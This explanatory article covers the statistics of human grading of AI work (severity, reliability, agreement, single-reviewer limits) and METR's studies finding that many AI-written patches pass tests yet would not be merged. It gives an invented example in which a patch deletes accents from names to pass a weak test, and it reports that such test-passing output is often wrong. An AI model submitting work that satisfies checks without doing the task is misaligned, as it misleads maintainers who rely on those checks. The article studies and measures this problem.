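# Human grading of subjective AI output: blinding, single reviewers and agreement between graders

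## Why people grade AI output, and what makes a grade trustworthy

In human grading, people score work that AI systems produce, such as a code change, a research report or an experiment plan. Companies and researchers use the scores to compare AI systems, to decide whether a system is ready for a particular job, and to check automated scores, which cost less. A person who scores the work is called a grader, and each piece of work is called an item. When the item is a code change, the grader is usually called a reviewer.

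People are slow and expensive, and they disagree with each other. Evaluators turn to them mostly for work that nothing cheaper can check.

### Work without an answer key

A computer can mark a multiplication by comparing it with the right product. It can also mark a mathematical proof if the proof is written in a formal language that a proof checker can read. There is no such check for a report on why a factory keeps missing its deadlines, because many different reports would be good and nobody can list them in advance. Two reports may also reach the same conclusion, one from solid evidence and the other by luck. Sometimes the answer comes too late, as when people learn whether a research direction was worth choosing only after following it for a while.

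Computer code sits in between, and discussing it requires a few terms. A patch is a set of changes to a program's source code. A pull request is a patch that someone submits to a project, usually with a short explanation. Maintainers look after the project and decide which patches to merge, or accept into it. Most projects also have a test suite, a collection of small programs that run the project's code and compare its output with the expected output. Merge-readiness is the judgement that a maintainer could merge a patch without further work.

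A test suite is an answer key only for the behaviour that somebody thought to test. Suppose an invoicing program crashes whenever a customer's name contains an accented letter, and an AI system submits a patch that deletes the accents before the program writes the invoice. One of the tests exports an invoice for a customer named Núñez and checks only that a file appears. The patch passes this test, even though the invoice misspells the name as Nunez. A maintainer who read the patch would reject it. The same maintainer might also reject a patch that gets the name right, because it copies forty lines that already exist elsewhere in the project or leaves the documentation describing the old behaviour.

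METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran an AI agent on a small set of real software tasks. The agent's code often passed every test case but very rarely passed manual review, according to METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025).

Performance on tasks that are easy to measure may also be a poor guide to performance on other tasks. AI companies train models heavily by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and the training rewards the attempts that succeed. This works best where a program can check whether an attempt succeeded. The research group Epoch AI, in *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, found faster progress on three metrics concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose correctness is harder to verify. So a developer can't judge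 the quality of a model's research plans from its mathematics score.

An alternative is to have a language model do the grading, which evaluators call a judge model. This is one kind of automated metric, meaning any score computed without a person, such as a test suite's result. A judge model can grade thousands of items in the time a person needs for a few. But someone has to check whether its grades are any good, and for work without an answer key, that means comparing them with human grades. Judge models can therefore greatly reduce the amount of human grading but not eliminate the need for it.

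### Verdicts, ratings and preferences

The simplest grade is an accept or reject verdict. A reviewer reads the invoice patch and decides whether the project could merge it as it stands. Somebody has to make that decision anyway, so the result is easy to interpret. If reviewers accept 12 of 40 patches, the acceptance rate is 30%. But the verdict leaves out how serious the problems are, so a patch with one badly named variable and a patch that wipes the customer database each count as one rejection.

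A rating places the item on a scale, such as 1 to 5 for how well a research report's evidence supports its conclusions. This distinguishes a report that falls slightly short from one that fails badly, but one grader's 3 may be another grader's 4. Graders differ in severity, a stable tendency to score higher or lower than other graders do. If a strict grader scores one system's reports and a lenient grader scores another's, the difference between the systems' average scores will partly reflect the graders' severity.

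In a preference judgment, the grader picks the better of two items made for the same task, such as two essays on the same question. The grader's severity has little effect, because the same person judges both. But a preference doesn't measure whether either item meets an absolute standard. One system's patches could win 80% of their comparisons with another's even if a maintainer would merge none from either.

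Which form to use depends on how the grades will be used. A project deciding whether to let an AI system submit patches needs verdicts. A company choosing between two versions of a model may need only preferences. Ratings are most useful when nearly all the work is still below the acceptable level, because they can show whether it is improving while verdicts would nearly all be rejections.

### Reliability and validity

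A rating depends on at least three things: the quality of the item, the severity of the grader, and chance, such as whether the grader was tired that afternoon. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the items. Statisticians usually measure variation by the variance, which is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, and the variances of independent influences add up. If the research reports in a study contribute 0.9 to the variance, severity 0.2 and chance 0.4, the total is 1.5. The reliability is then 0.9 / 1.5 = 0.6, and the other 40% of the variation comes from the graders and chance.

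Reliability depends on the items as much as on the graders. If the same people graded reports so alike that the items contributed only 0.3, reliability would drop to 0.3 / 0.9, about 0.33, even though nobody had graded any worse. A difference in reliability between two studies may therefore come from the items rather than the graders.

Validity is a separate matter: whether the scores measure the quality that the study set out to measure. Graders who scored reports by counting the references would be almost perfectly reliable, since any two people who count carefully get the same number. They would also tell us very little about whether the reports were right. (The reverse doesn't work. Scores that are mostly chance can't track quality, or anything else, very closely.)

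Two graders can agree completely and still misjudge the work. In an invented example, reviewers A and B are good programmers who have never worked on a particular invoicing program. They separately read ten patches to it, and both accept the same seven and reject the same three. The project's maintainer then reviews all ten and accepts only four of those seven. The other three change customers' names in ways that look harmless to anyone who doesn't know that the tax office matches invoices by exact name. A and B judged 70% of the patches ready to merge, but only 40% were ready by the maintainer's standard.

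No statistic computed from A's and B's verdicts could have revealed this, because both sets of verdicts contain the same mistake. If the study had paired reviewer A with the maintainer instead, they would have agreed on only seven of the ten patches, accepting four and rejecting three, but the study would have been better. The maintainer can also be wrong, but knows something about the tax office that A and B do not.

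Graders can share a bias, an error that pushes their scores in the same direction. Random disagreement scatters their scores in both directions around the level they tend towards. Averaging more graders' scores reduces only the effect of the scatter. Suppose fluent prose impresses everyone, so that all graders score AI-written essays 0.8 points too high on average on a 5-point scale, and each grader's score also scatters around that inflated level with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 1 point. If the graders' random errors are independent, averaging *n* graders' scores divides the scatter by √*n*, and the typical error of the average is √(0.8² + 1/*n*).

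| Graders per essay | Scatter of the average | Shared bias | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.28 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

Going from one grader to four improves the grade noticeably, but going from 16 to 100 barely helps. The average is still about 0.8 points too high because the graders share a bias, and the small spread around it can make it look more accurate than it is. Hiding who made the essay, telling graders what to disregard, or choosing graders who know the subject can reduce that bias.

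### METR's staff-scored evaluation designs

On 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements of public AI models. METR is best known for its time horizon, which measures a model's ability by how long the tasks it can complete would take a skilled person. The time horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, on tasks whose results METR can mostly check automatically. The update also included open-ended tasks, which people had to judge.

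In one of these, models had to design new AI evaluations (tests for AI systems) that METR could use in its own research, and METR staff scored the designs. This choice of graders makes sense because METR's researchers are well placed to judge whether METR would learn something it needs to know from an evaluation, which can't be checked against an answer key.

The designs did poorly, but press accounts report the verdict differently. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, writes that staff judged none of them good enough for METR to use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that staff considered none of them useful. This is a different verdict, since a design can contain a useful idea and still be unfit to run. Both accounts quote METR as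 saying that models were "clearly below the bar" on this task a year ago and that newer ones, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, are "borderline above the bar".

That last phrase is hard to reconcile with a result of zero. If the bar was whether METR could use the design, a design above it should have been usable. Perhaps the bar was lower, or perhaps "borderline" summarizes ratings on several criteria while the zero comes from a single yes-or-no question. Neither news account gives the wording of the question staff answered, the number of people who scored each design, or whether they knew which model had made it. How far the result can be trusted depends on those details. The comparison with a year ago also assumes that the bar stayed the same, but graders who have seen a year of better designs may well have become stricter. The designs probably did improve, but the improvement is much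 less certain than a doubling time measured on checkable tasks.

METR also asked models to grade philosophical arguments, and in both accounts they did worse than humans. METR (2026) included a similar task, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, among the five it used to test Claude Opus 5.5 before its release. The task draws on a dataset of rated conceptual arguments. Such ratings can serve as a substitute answer key, because once people have scored the arguments, evaluators can compare any number of judge models with those scores. If the human raters shared a bias, a judge model with the same bias will look accurate.

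Faisal reports that there are few judgement tasks, which makes it hard to predict how fast models will improve on them. METR's Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". In the same week, OpenAI also reported that its models do worse on the real-world tasks its employees assign them than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite, although Newsroom America notes that people disagree about how to interpret the difference.

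### The order of the work

A grading study goes through the steps below roughly in sequence. Mistakes in the early ones are the hardest to repair afterwards.

1. **Decide what the graders judge.** "Could the project merge this patch as it stands?" and "Is this a good patch?" are different questions and will get different answers. The choice of question largely settles whether the grade is a verdict, a rating or a preference.
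2. **Blind the items.** Blinding means hiding from graders information that could sway them, above all who or what made the item. It has to come before anyone starts grading, because a grader who has seen the name of the model can't forget it on request.
3. **Write the rubric,** the instructions that tell graders what counts and how much. It is best to try it out on items from outside the study, so that the wording can still change.
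4. **Assign graders to items.** At least some items should go to two or more graders who score them independently. These items are the overlap sample, and without one there is no agreement to measure.
5. **Measure agreement,** using the scores that graders gave before they talked to each other. Two reviewers who each accept nearly everything will agree most of the time whatever the patches are like, so the study also needs chance-corrected agreement: agreement beyond what graders would reach if they scored independently of the items.
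6. **Combine the scores** into one result per item. Where graders disagree, the study needs a rule fixed in advance, which may be an average, a majority vote or adjudication, meaning that the graders discuss the item or a further grader settles it.
7. **Calibrate the automated metrics** by comparing them with the human scores on the same items. This comes last because it carries over any error in those scores. A judge model tuned to match reviewers A and B would accept the patches that alter customers' names, and it would go on accepting them in every project that used it.

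## What one reviewer's scores cannot tell you

The cheapest way to run a grading study is to have one person grade everything. Such a study has no overlap sample, but it still produces an average score or an acceptance rate, usually with an error bar. That error bar is far too small for most of the conclusions people want to draw, and grading more items barely helps.

### The parts of a score

Suppose graders rate research reports on a five-point scale. A simple model treats each score as a sum:

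score = average + item quality + grader severity + leftover disagreement

The average is the mean score that all suitable graders would give to all reports of this kind. Item quality is how far one report lies above or below that average. Severity is negative for a strict grader and positive for a lenient one. Leftover disagreement is the rest of the score. If the average is 3.1, then a good report (+0.8) that goes to a strict grader (−0.5) who dislikes its structure (−0.4) gets 3.1 + 0.8 − 0.5 − 0.4 = 3.

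The leftover term combines a grader's lasting reaction to a particular item with chance variation from one scoring to the next. When each grader scores each item only once, nobody can separate the two. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026), which uses a similar model to compare AI systems, therefore treats them as a single term.

With only one grader, the same severity affects every score, so the scores can't separate the quality of the output from the severity of the grader. An average score of 3.1 could mean a true average of 3.6 and a grader who is half a point too strict, or a true average of 2.6 and a grader who is half a point too lenient. The individual scores could be identical in both cases.

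One grader's scores combine item quality with leftover disagreement, and the scores alone can't separate the two. Suppose the scores have a variance of 1.64. If 1 of that comes from the reports and 0.64 from leftover disagreement, the grader's ranking of the reports is fairly informative, but if the split is 0.2 and 1.44, the ranking is mostly noise. The scores look the same in both cases, so we can't use them to estimate their own reliability.

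A second grader on the same reports solves much of this. Subtract one grader's score from the other's on each report, and the average and the item quality drop out. The mean of the differences estimates how much stricter one grader is than the other, and their spread comes from leftover disagreement alone. (This still doesn't reveal which of the two is closer to graders in general.)

### Why more items barely help

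Suppose one grader scores 100 reports, and the standard deviations are 1 for item quality, 0.5 for severity and 0.8 for leftover disagreement. Researchers usually compute the standard error, the typical distance between a study's average and the true one, by dividing the standard deviation of the scores by the square root of their number. The scores here have a standard deviation of √(1² + 0.8²) = 1.28, so this naive standard error is 1.28 / √100 = 0.13.

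A reviewer's severity shifts every score by the same amount, which changes the average but not the spread, so that calculation doesn't include it. The true standard error is √(0.5² + 1.64/100) = 0.52, four times as large.

| Design | Scores collected | Naive standard error | True standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One grader, 100 items | 100 | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| One grader, 400 items | 400 | 0.06 | 0.50 |
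| Four graders, the same 100 items | 400 | 0.11 | 0.27 |

If the lone grader's 100 scores average 3.2, the naive 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.9 to 3.5, but the correct one runs from 2.2 to 4.2. Quadrupling the number of items halves the naive standard error but barely changes the true one. Collecting those 400 scores from four people instead of one reduces the true error much more. Even dividing the original 100 items among four graders, 25 each, lowers the standard error to 0.28 without adding any grading, although the study still can't measure agreement because no two graders score the same item.

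Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, examined how significance tests change when the analysis ignores the habits a rater carries from one item to the next. They took 350 conversations that 123 people had all rated for safety, and simulated comparisons between two AI models, one of which they had deliberately made worse. When they drew new raters for each conversation, which ignores those habits, 5,000 ratings gave a p-value (the probability of a difference at least that large if the models were equally good) of 0.019 for one metric. When they kept the same raters across conversations, it rose to 0.045. On a set of social media comments, whose raters each worked through a batch of 20, keeping the same raters meant that several metrics needed 2,500 ratings instead of 500 to reach significance. Both datasets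 had many raters, but with a single reviewer there is nobody else to resample, so the analysis can't estimate how much of the error comes from the choice of reviewer.

The penalty depends heavily on the assumed 0.5 for severity, and real values vary a lot. *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')* (McManus, Thompson and Mollon, 2006) measured severity in a British clinical examination for doctors, where two examiners watch each candidate together and mark independently. Across 1,259 examiners, it attributed about 12% of the variance in the main effects to severity and 87% to the candidates. The standard deviation of severity was therefore a little over a third of the candidates', somewhat below the half assumed here. By contrast, *Inter-rater reliability in clinical assessments* cites a communication skills test in which examiners' severity accounted for 44% of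 the variance in scores and students' ability for only 10.3%.

At the other extreme, *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports that pairs of trained essay raters differed in severity by only 0.7–1.0% of the score range, or at most 0.04 points on a five-point scale. With differences that small, one grader would be nearly as good as four. But researchers who use only one grader can't tell whether the differences in severity between graders are small or large.

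### What an acceptance rate leaves open

A reviewer who gives verdicts can go wrong in two ways, by rejecting patches that are ready to merge and by accepting patches that are not. The acceptance rate depends on both:

observed rate = p × Se + (1 − p)(1 − Sp)

Here p is the true share of patches that are ready by the study's standard. Sensitivity (Se) is the probability that the reviewer accepts a ready patch, and specificity (Sp) is the probability that the reviewer rejects an unready one. The first term is therefore the share of all patches that are ready and accepted, and the second is the share that are unready but accepted.

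Suppose a reviewer accepts 65 of 130 patches, or 50%. At least two very different situations fit this result:

| Reviewer | Se | Sp | Patches truly ready | Ready and accepted | Unready but accepted | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.95 | 0.70 | 40 (31%) | 38 | 27 | 65 |
| Strict | 0.70 | 0.95 | 90 (69%) | 63 | 2 | 65 |

Both reviewers judge most patches correctly, yet the same acceptance rate means 31% in one case and 69% in the other.

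Anyone who knows Se and Sp can solve the equation for the true share: p = (observed rate + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1). *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies this formula to judge models and credits it to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. You can't estimate Se or Sp from one reviewer's verdicts alone. Mixing in known-good patches gives an estimate of Se, but estimating Sp requires patches that are known to be unready and look as plausible as the rest.

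The correction also magnifies noise. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against applying it indiscriminately and notes that its variance grows as the divisor shrinks. In both cases above, the divisor is 0.65, so the sampling error on 130 patches rises from 4.4 to 6.7 percentage points, even with Se and Sp known exactly. If Se and Sp add up to 1, the reviewer accepts ready and unready patches equally often, and the acceptance rate contains no information about p.

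### Grading the same work twice

A lone reviewer can usefully grade some items again a few weeks later, but the differences between the two sets of scores reflect only momentary chance. Subtracting the first score from the second removes the reviewer's severity, along with the average and the item's quality, because the same person gave both scores. A reviewer who is a full point too strict in March and again in April looks perfectly consistent. Subtraction also removes lasting tastes, since someone who rejects any patch containing a long function will reject it both times.

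Re-grading can also reveal drift, where the reviewer becomes stricter or more lenient over time. *Correction as Annotation* (2026), a project in which one person corrected a program's grammatical analyses of medieval Latin, identifies drift in that person's judgments as the risk to guard against. Drift is the right risk to monitor with only one annotator, but finding no drift doesn't show how strict the annotator was to begin with.

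In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how consistent raters were with themselves and with each other. Eight people rated how similar pairs of AI responses were in meaning, on a five-point scale. When shown some pairs again after a long delay, they repeated their exact rating 19 times out of 24 and never moved by more than one point. Two different people came within one point of each other only 81.5% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for complete agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance, was just 0.33 between people. The 24 repeats are a small sample, but anyone who saw only those would have thought the ratings far more reliable than they were.

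A reviewer's severity may also persist from one session to the next. *Investigating possible ethnicity and sex bias in clinical examiners* compared examiners' severity in two versions of the British clinical examination and found a moderate correlation of 0.40.

### Twenty-eight graders and forty programming assignments

A study at King's College London came close to testing what happens when a different person grades the same code. In *How Consistent Are Humans When Grading Programming Assignments?*, Messer, Brown and colleagues (2024) recruited 28 students, from third-year undergraduates to PhD students, and divided them into seven groups of four. The four members of each group independently graded the same 40 Java programs by first-year students, in two batches of 20. They used the course's rubric and gave letter grades from F to A++ for correctness, code elegance, readability and documentation.

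The graders agreed very little. Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.22 for correctness and 0.10 for code elegance, and the best group reached 0.45 on correctness. Krippendorff's usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667. Most programs earned high grades, which can push alpha down, so the researchers also computed Gwet's AC2, which is less sensitive to this. It averaged 0.63 for correctness and 0.59 for elegance, much higher but still below 0.667.

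Four graders in the same group gave one program a D, a C−, a B+ and an A+ for correctness. The program opened three windows when it ran, one of which did nothing visible. The two harsher graders penalised this heavily, while the two more generous ones gave more weight to the features the students had completed. Each grade is defensible. A study with one grader would have recorded only one of them, with nothing to suggest that the other three were possible.

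The researchers also repeated one program from the first batch in the second without telling the graders. Six graders noticed. Of the 22 who did not, only one gave the program the same four grades both times. Across all 28, the two grades for correctness differed by an average of 1.79 steps (a step is, say, from B to B+), and those for code elegance by 1.25. In interviews afterwards, 24 of the 28 said they had graded consistently. Some of the disagreement between graders was therefore probably due to each grader's own inconsistency, although one duplicate per person is weak evidence of how much.

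Experienced maintainers should agree more than these graders did. Most of the graders had never graded before, and they received no training. An error in preparing the files also stopped some programs from compiling, so two members of one group failed a program that the other two gave an A and an A+. The study is better evidence that a rubric alone doesn't produce agreement than of how much professional reviewers disagree.

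### When one reviewer is enough

Software projects often rely on a single reviewer too, which is a fair defense of studies that do so. *The Impact of Human Factors on the Participation Decision of Reviewers* (2018) describes this practice in Gerrit, a code review tool in which reviewers score patches from −2 to +2. A +1 means that the reviewer agrees with the patch but wants someone else to confirm it, while a +2 gets it merged. If a study asks whether one particular maintainer would merge a system's patches, that maintainer's verdict is by definition the answer. The maintainer's severity is then part of what the study measures, so the naive standard error of 0.13 is correct.

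One reviewer's scores cannot show that patches are merge-ready in general, since another maintainer might have decided differently. In *Code Reviews with Divergent Review Scores*, Hirao, McIntosh and colleagues (2021) analysed 49,694 reviews from OpenStack and Qt, two large open-source communities, and found that 15–37% of the patch revisions they studied drew both positive and negative scores. Where the opposing scores were equally strong, the projects still merged 71% of the patches. The objectors may still have been right, because developers often revise a patch during review. The contested patches that were merged involved one or two more reviewers, on average, than uncontested ones. Several people may shape a decision that one person finally makes, and a study that records a single verdict leaves out their influence.

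The case for using a single reviewer is stronger when comparing systems. If the same person grades systems A and B, their severity affects both averages equally and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. With 100 separate items per system and the standard deviations used earlier, the difference has a standard error of 0.18, compared with 0.73 if a different person grades each system.

In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) simulated many small machine translation studies from a large set of professional translators' ratings. For English to German, giving all systems' translations of a document to the same rater roughly doubled the chance that a repeated study would confirm the first one's significant differences. With a fixed budget, they even recommend one rating per item, to cover more documents. *Enhancing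 Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) groups translations the same way, with three annotators for every translation of a document.

Riley and colleagues' advice concerns rankings, however, and they explicitly leave aside how good any one system is in absolute terms. They also recommend dividing the documents equally among a pool of raters, rather than hiring only one. A grader's severity cancels out exactly only if it is the same towards every system. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that statistical models usually assume constant severity and that this may be unrealistic. A reviewer who hates long comments will mark down a system that writes them on every patch, and hiding the system's name won't prevent it. Suppose each grader has a leaning for or against each system, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The standard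 error of the difference then rises from 0.18 to 0.46, and no number of extra items can bring it below 0.42.

When a reviewer gives accept-or-reject verdicts, the measured difference between two systems' acceptance rates is (Se + Sp − 1) times the true difference. With either reviewer from the table of 130 patches, the better system would still come out ahead, but a true gap of 20 percentage points would be measured as 13.

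Finally, some effects are too large for any plausible grader severity to explain. If severity has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, about 95% of graders lie within one point of the average grader, so a system that scores two points below the acceptable level is almost certainly below it. Verdicts need a larger margin than one might expect, however. McManus and colleagues describe a strict examiner in an earlier version of their examination whose 367 candidates passed 46.3% of the time, compared with 66.0% for the other candidates. This one examiner lowered the pass rate by about 20 percentage points even though each candidate had a second examiner and the two had to agree on a mark.

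Very low acceptance rates are easier to trust than very high ones. Suppose half the patches are ready. A reviewer who accepts only 5% of them must be rejecting at least nine in ten of the ready ones, and including a few known-good patches would reveal that. If the reviewer accepts 95% instead, at least nine in ten of the unready patches must be getting accepted. Known-good patches wouldn't reveal this error, because the reviewer would accept them too.

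One study can also have both large and small effects. In all three projects in METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), maintainers accepted far fewer AI-written patches than passed the automated tests. The smaller effect, a slower rise in the maintainers' acceptance rate than in the tests' pass rate, did not hold in one project.

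## Merge-readiness judged by one maintainer per patch

METR has twice had people judge whether AI-written patches were ready to merge, and compared their verdicts with automated test results. In the first study, METR's own staff read a handful of patches. In the second, maintainers reviewed several hundred without being told who had written them, but only one maintainer reviewed each patch.

### Fifteen patches, none mergeable

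In METR's *Research Update* (August 2025), an AI agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, 15 from stdlib-js and 3 from hypothesis. The tasks had taken human maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours, with an average of 1.3 hours. METR scored the agent's code using tests that a human developer had written for each task and that the agent never saw. The agent's code passed all of a task's tests 38% of the time (±19 percentage points).

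METR staff, who had not written the original human patches, then reviewed 15 of the agent's patches by hand. They checked for five kinds of failure and counted a patch as mergeable only if it had none.

| Failure | Patches that failed the tests (11) | Patches that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests for the new code | 91% | 100% |
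| Documentation missing or below the project's standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting, style or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

None of the 15 patches was mergeable, not even the four that had passed the tests. Every patch had at least three of the five types of failure, so a reviewer who ignored both missing tests and poor documentation would still have found something wrong with all of them.

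However, the reviewers estimated that a person would need only 42 minutes on average to make a patch mergeable, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. That is about a third of the time the original developers took to do the whole task. METR describes these estimates as very rough.

We can't conclude much about code that passes tests from four patches. If maintainers would merge 60% of such patches, a sample of four would still contain no mergeable ones about 3% of the time. The reviewers also knew that an AI system had written the patches, and METR didn't have them review any human patches in the same way. So we can't tell how many acceptable patches these reviewers would have turned down.

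### Four maintainers and 343 patches

In March 2026, METR published a larger study that dealt with several of these problems. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task describes a problem that a human developer fixed, and the benchmark runs tests from that fix. METR recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. These three projects account for 95 of the tasks.

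The patches came from five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024), Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025), Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), GPT-5 (August 2025) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025). The study provides no direct evidence about newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra. As of mid-November 2026, METR's *Notes* page of shorter research updates listed no repeat of the study with newer models.

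The maintainers reviewed 296 AI patches, of which 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years earlier. METR calls these golden patches, and they show how often the maintainers accept work that a project has already accepted.

METR didn't disclose the source of any patch, since knowing it could affect the verdict. Roy (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* and found that AI authorship was not by itself a reason for rejection. But some said they scrutinised a patch differently when they couldn't see a person taking responsibility for it.

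METR asked the maintainers to review as they normally would, with two exceptions. They couldn't run the project's automated checks, because METR had uploaded each patch to an old version of the code, so METR told them the patches had passed tests. It also asked them to ignore missing tests, because nobody had instructed the models to write any. The maintainer either accepted each patch or requested changes, gave a main reason for any rejection, and rated the patch's progress towards being mergeable from 0 to 100%.

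Maintainers saw the same task several times, with patches from different models, and might have become stricter or more lenient over time. METR checked whether their verdicts changed with the order of review, controlling for the model and the task. The acceptance rate rose by 1.6 percentage points with each wave of reviews (standard error 3.7). This is no sign of an order effect, but it doesn't rule out a drift of several points per wave.

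The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches. Their acceptance rate for AI patches was on average 34.9 percentage points below the share that passed the tests, counting every patch that failed the tests as a rejection. METR's headline figure is smaller, 24.2 points, because METR first divides the maintainers' acceptance rates by 68%. The two gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and satisfied a maintainer on about 23%, or 33% after the division.

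### Dividing by 68%

The reasoning behind the division is simple. All the human patches had been good enough to merge, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. If they also reject about a third of the good AI patches, then a model with a raw acceptance rate of 34% really produces mergeable patches 34 / 68 = 50% of the time. (The tests accept every human patch, so their pass rates stay the same.)

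This adjustment is sensible and only possible in a study with known-good items, but the corrected figure is much less certain than it looks.

The 68% comes from only 47 patches, of which the maintainers accepted about 32. Its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 54% to 80%. Even if the 34% were exact, dividing it by each end of that interval would give a range of 43% to 63%. METR states that its published confidence intervals leave out this uncertainty.

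Dividing by 68% also assumes that the maintainers never accept a bad patch. It is the acceptance-rate formula from the previous section with a sensitivity of 0.68 and a specificity of 1. If the maintainers also accept 10% of bad patches, the specificity is 0.9 and the corrected rate becomes (0.34 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.68 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.24 / 0.58, or 41% instead of 50%. Known-good patches can't be used to measure how often maintainers accept bad ones, but if METR is right that the 68% reflects noise in the maintainers' decisions, they probably also accept some bad patches by accident.

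Good AI patches and good human patches may not have faced the same risk of rejection. METR acknowledges that maintainers may have recognised some of the human patches, since their own projects had merged them. If that made the maintainers more generous, they would accept fewer than 68% of equally good but unfamiliar patches, and the AI figures should be higher. Maintainers could also have recognised some AI patches from habits typical of AI-written code.

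A single baseline covers four maintainers, who reviewed an average of about 12 human patches each. Suppose one maintainer accepts 50% of good patches and another accepts 86%. If each accepts 34% of a model's patches, the corrected rates should be 68% and 40%, but dividing both by the average baseline of 68% gives 50% for each. The error may partly cancel in the overall average, but it could badly distort a comparison between projects.

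### Why the human patches don't measure agreement

METR takes the rejected human patches as evidence of noise, meaning that the verdict depends partly on the maintainer's subjective judgment. The best evidence for this is how close those patches came to being mergeable. The maintainers rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to mergeable but accepted only 68%, so at least eight of the 15 or so rejected patches must have been rated that close.

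Another explanation is that standards have changed. A project might have merged a patch in 2019 that no current maintainer would accept, perhaps because the project now requires clearer error messages. Such a patch could also be a near miss. If this explanation is right, the judgments aren't noisy, and the maintainers would reject the same patches again.

The two explanations predict very different rates of agreement between two maintainers. If each maintainer independently rejects 32% of the human patches at random, both accept a patch with probability 0.68² = 0.46 and both reject it with probability 0.32² = 0.10, so they agree on only 56% of patches. If the rejections reflect changed standards that all maintainers share, the two agree on nearly all patches.

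| Cause of the rejections | Both accept | One accepts, one rejects | Both reject | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent noise | 46% | 44% | 10% | 56% |
| A mixture of the two | 58% | 20% | 22% | 80% |
| Shared standards | 68% | 0% | 32% | 100% |

In every row, each maintainer accepts 68%. More generally, let *q* be the share of suitable maintainers who would accept a particular patch. The acceptance rate reveals only the average of *q* across patches, but agreement also depends on its variance *v*:

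agreement = 0.56 + 2*v*

If every patch has a 68% chance of being accepted by a randomly chosen maintainer, two maintainers judging independently will agree on a patch 56% of the time. If instead all maintainers would accept the same 68% of patches and reject the rest, they will always agree. The variance in acceptance probability across patches is zero in the first case and 0.22 in the second, and it cannot be estimated from a single verdict per patch.

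The original decisions to merge the human patches can't be used as second verdicts to measure agreement between graders. METR selected only patches that had been merged, so the original verdict is always "accept". The current maintainers agree with it 68% of the time, but a reviewer who accepted 68% of the patches at random would agree equally often. Chance-corrected agreement is therefore zero however good the maintainers are. An overlap sample, in which two maintainers grade the same patches, would avoid this problem, and it should include some bad patches.

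METR randomly divided the scikit-learn patches between the project's two maintainers in the study. They graded none in common, so their agreement can't be measured. The random split would allow a comparison of their severity, but METR doesn't report their acceptance rates separately.

In ordinary code review, Hirao and colleagues found opposing scores on 15–37% of patch revisions, which suggests that real agreement lies somewhere between the extremes. But those reviewers could see each other's scores, so their verdicts weren't independent. In 70% of the patches with opposing scores, the positive scores came first, and the researchers suggest that later reviewers may have felt pressure to find fault before the project merged the patch. Some abandoned patches had also run into problems outside the code, such as release planning or another developer's solution to the same problem, and METR's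 maintainers had none of these reasons to disagree.

Which of METR's two gaps is more meaningful depends on why maintainers rejected the human patches. If the rejections are noise, good AI patches are rejected the same way, and some correction like METR's is appropriate. But if standards have risen, the rejected human patches aren't mergeable today, and neither are AI patches rejected for the same reasons. Dividing by the human acceptance rate would then give AI systems credit for patches that maintainers wouldn't merge now, and the uncorrected gap of 34.9 points would be the better estimate.

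### The gap survives

Whichever correction is right, the maintainers accepted far fewer AI patches than passed the tests. The gap is consistent across METR's breakdown. Standard errors are in parentheses, and all rows except the second use the division by 68%.

| Patches included | Tests minus maintainers (percentage points) | Tests' yearly gain minus maintainers' (points per year) |
|---|---|---|
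| All | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| All, without the division | 34.9 (2.2) | 15.5 (4.6) |
| Without GPT-5 | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
| scikit-learn only | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx only | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest only | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |

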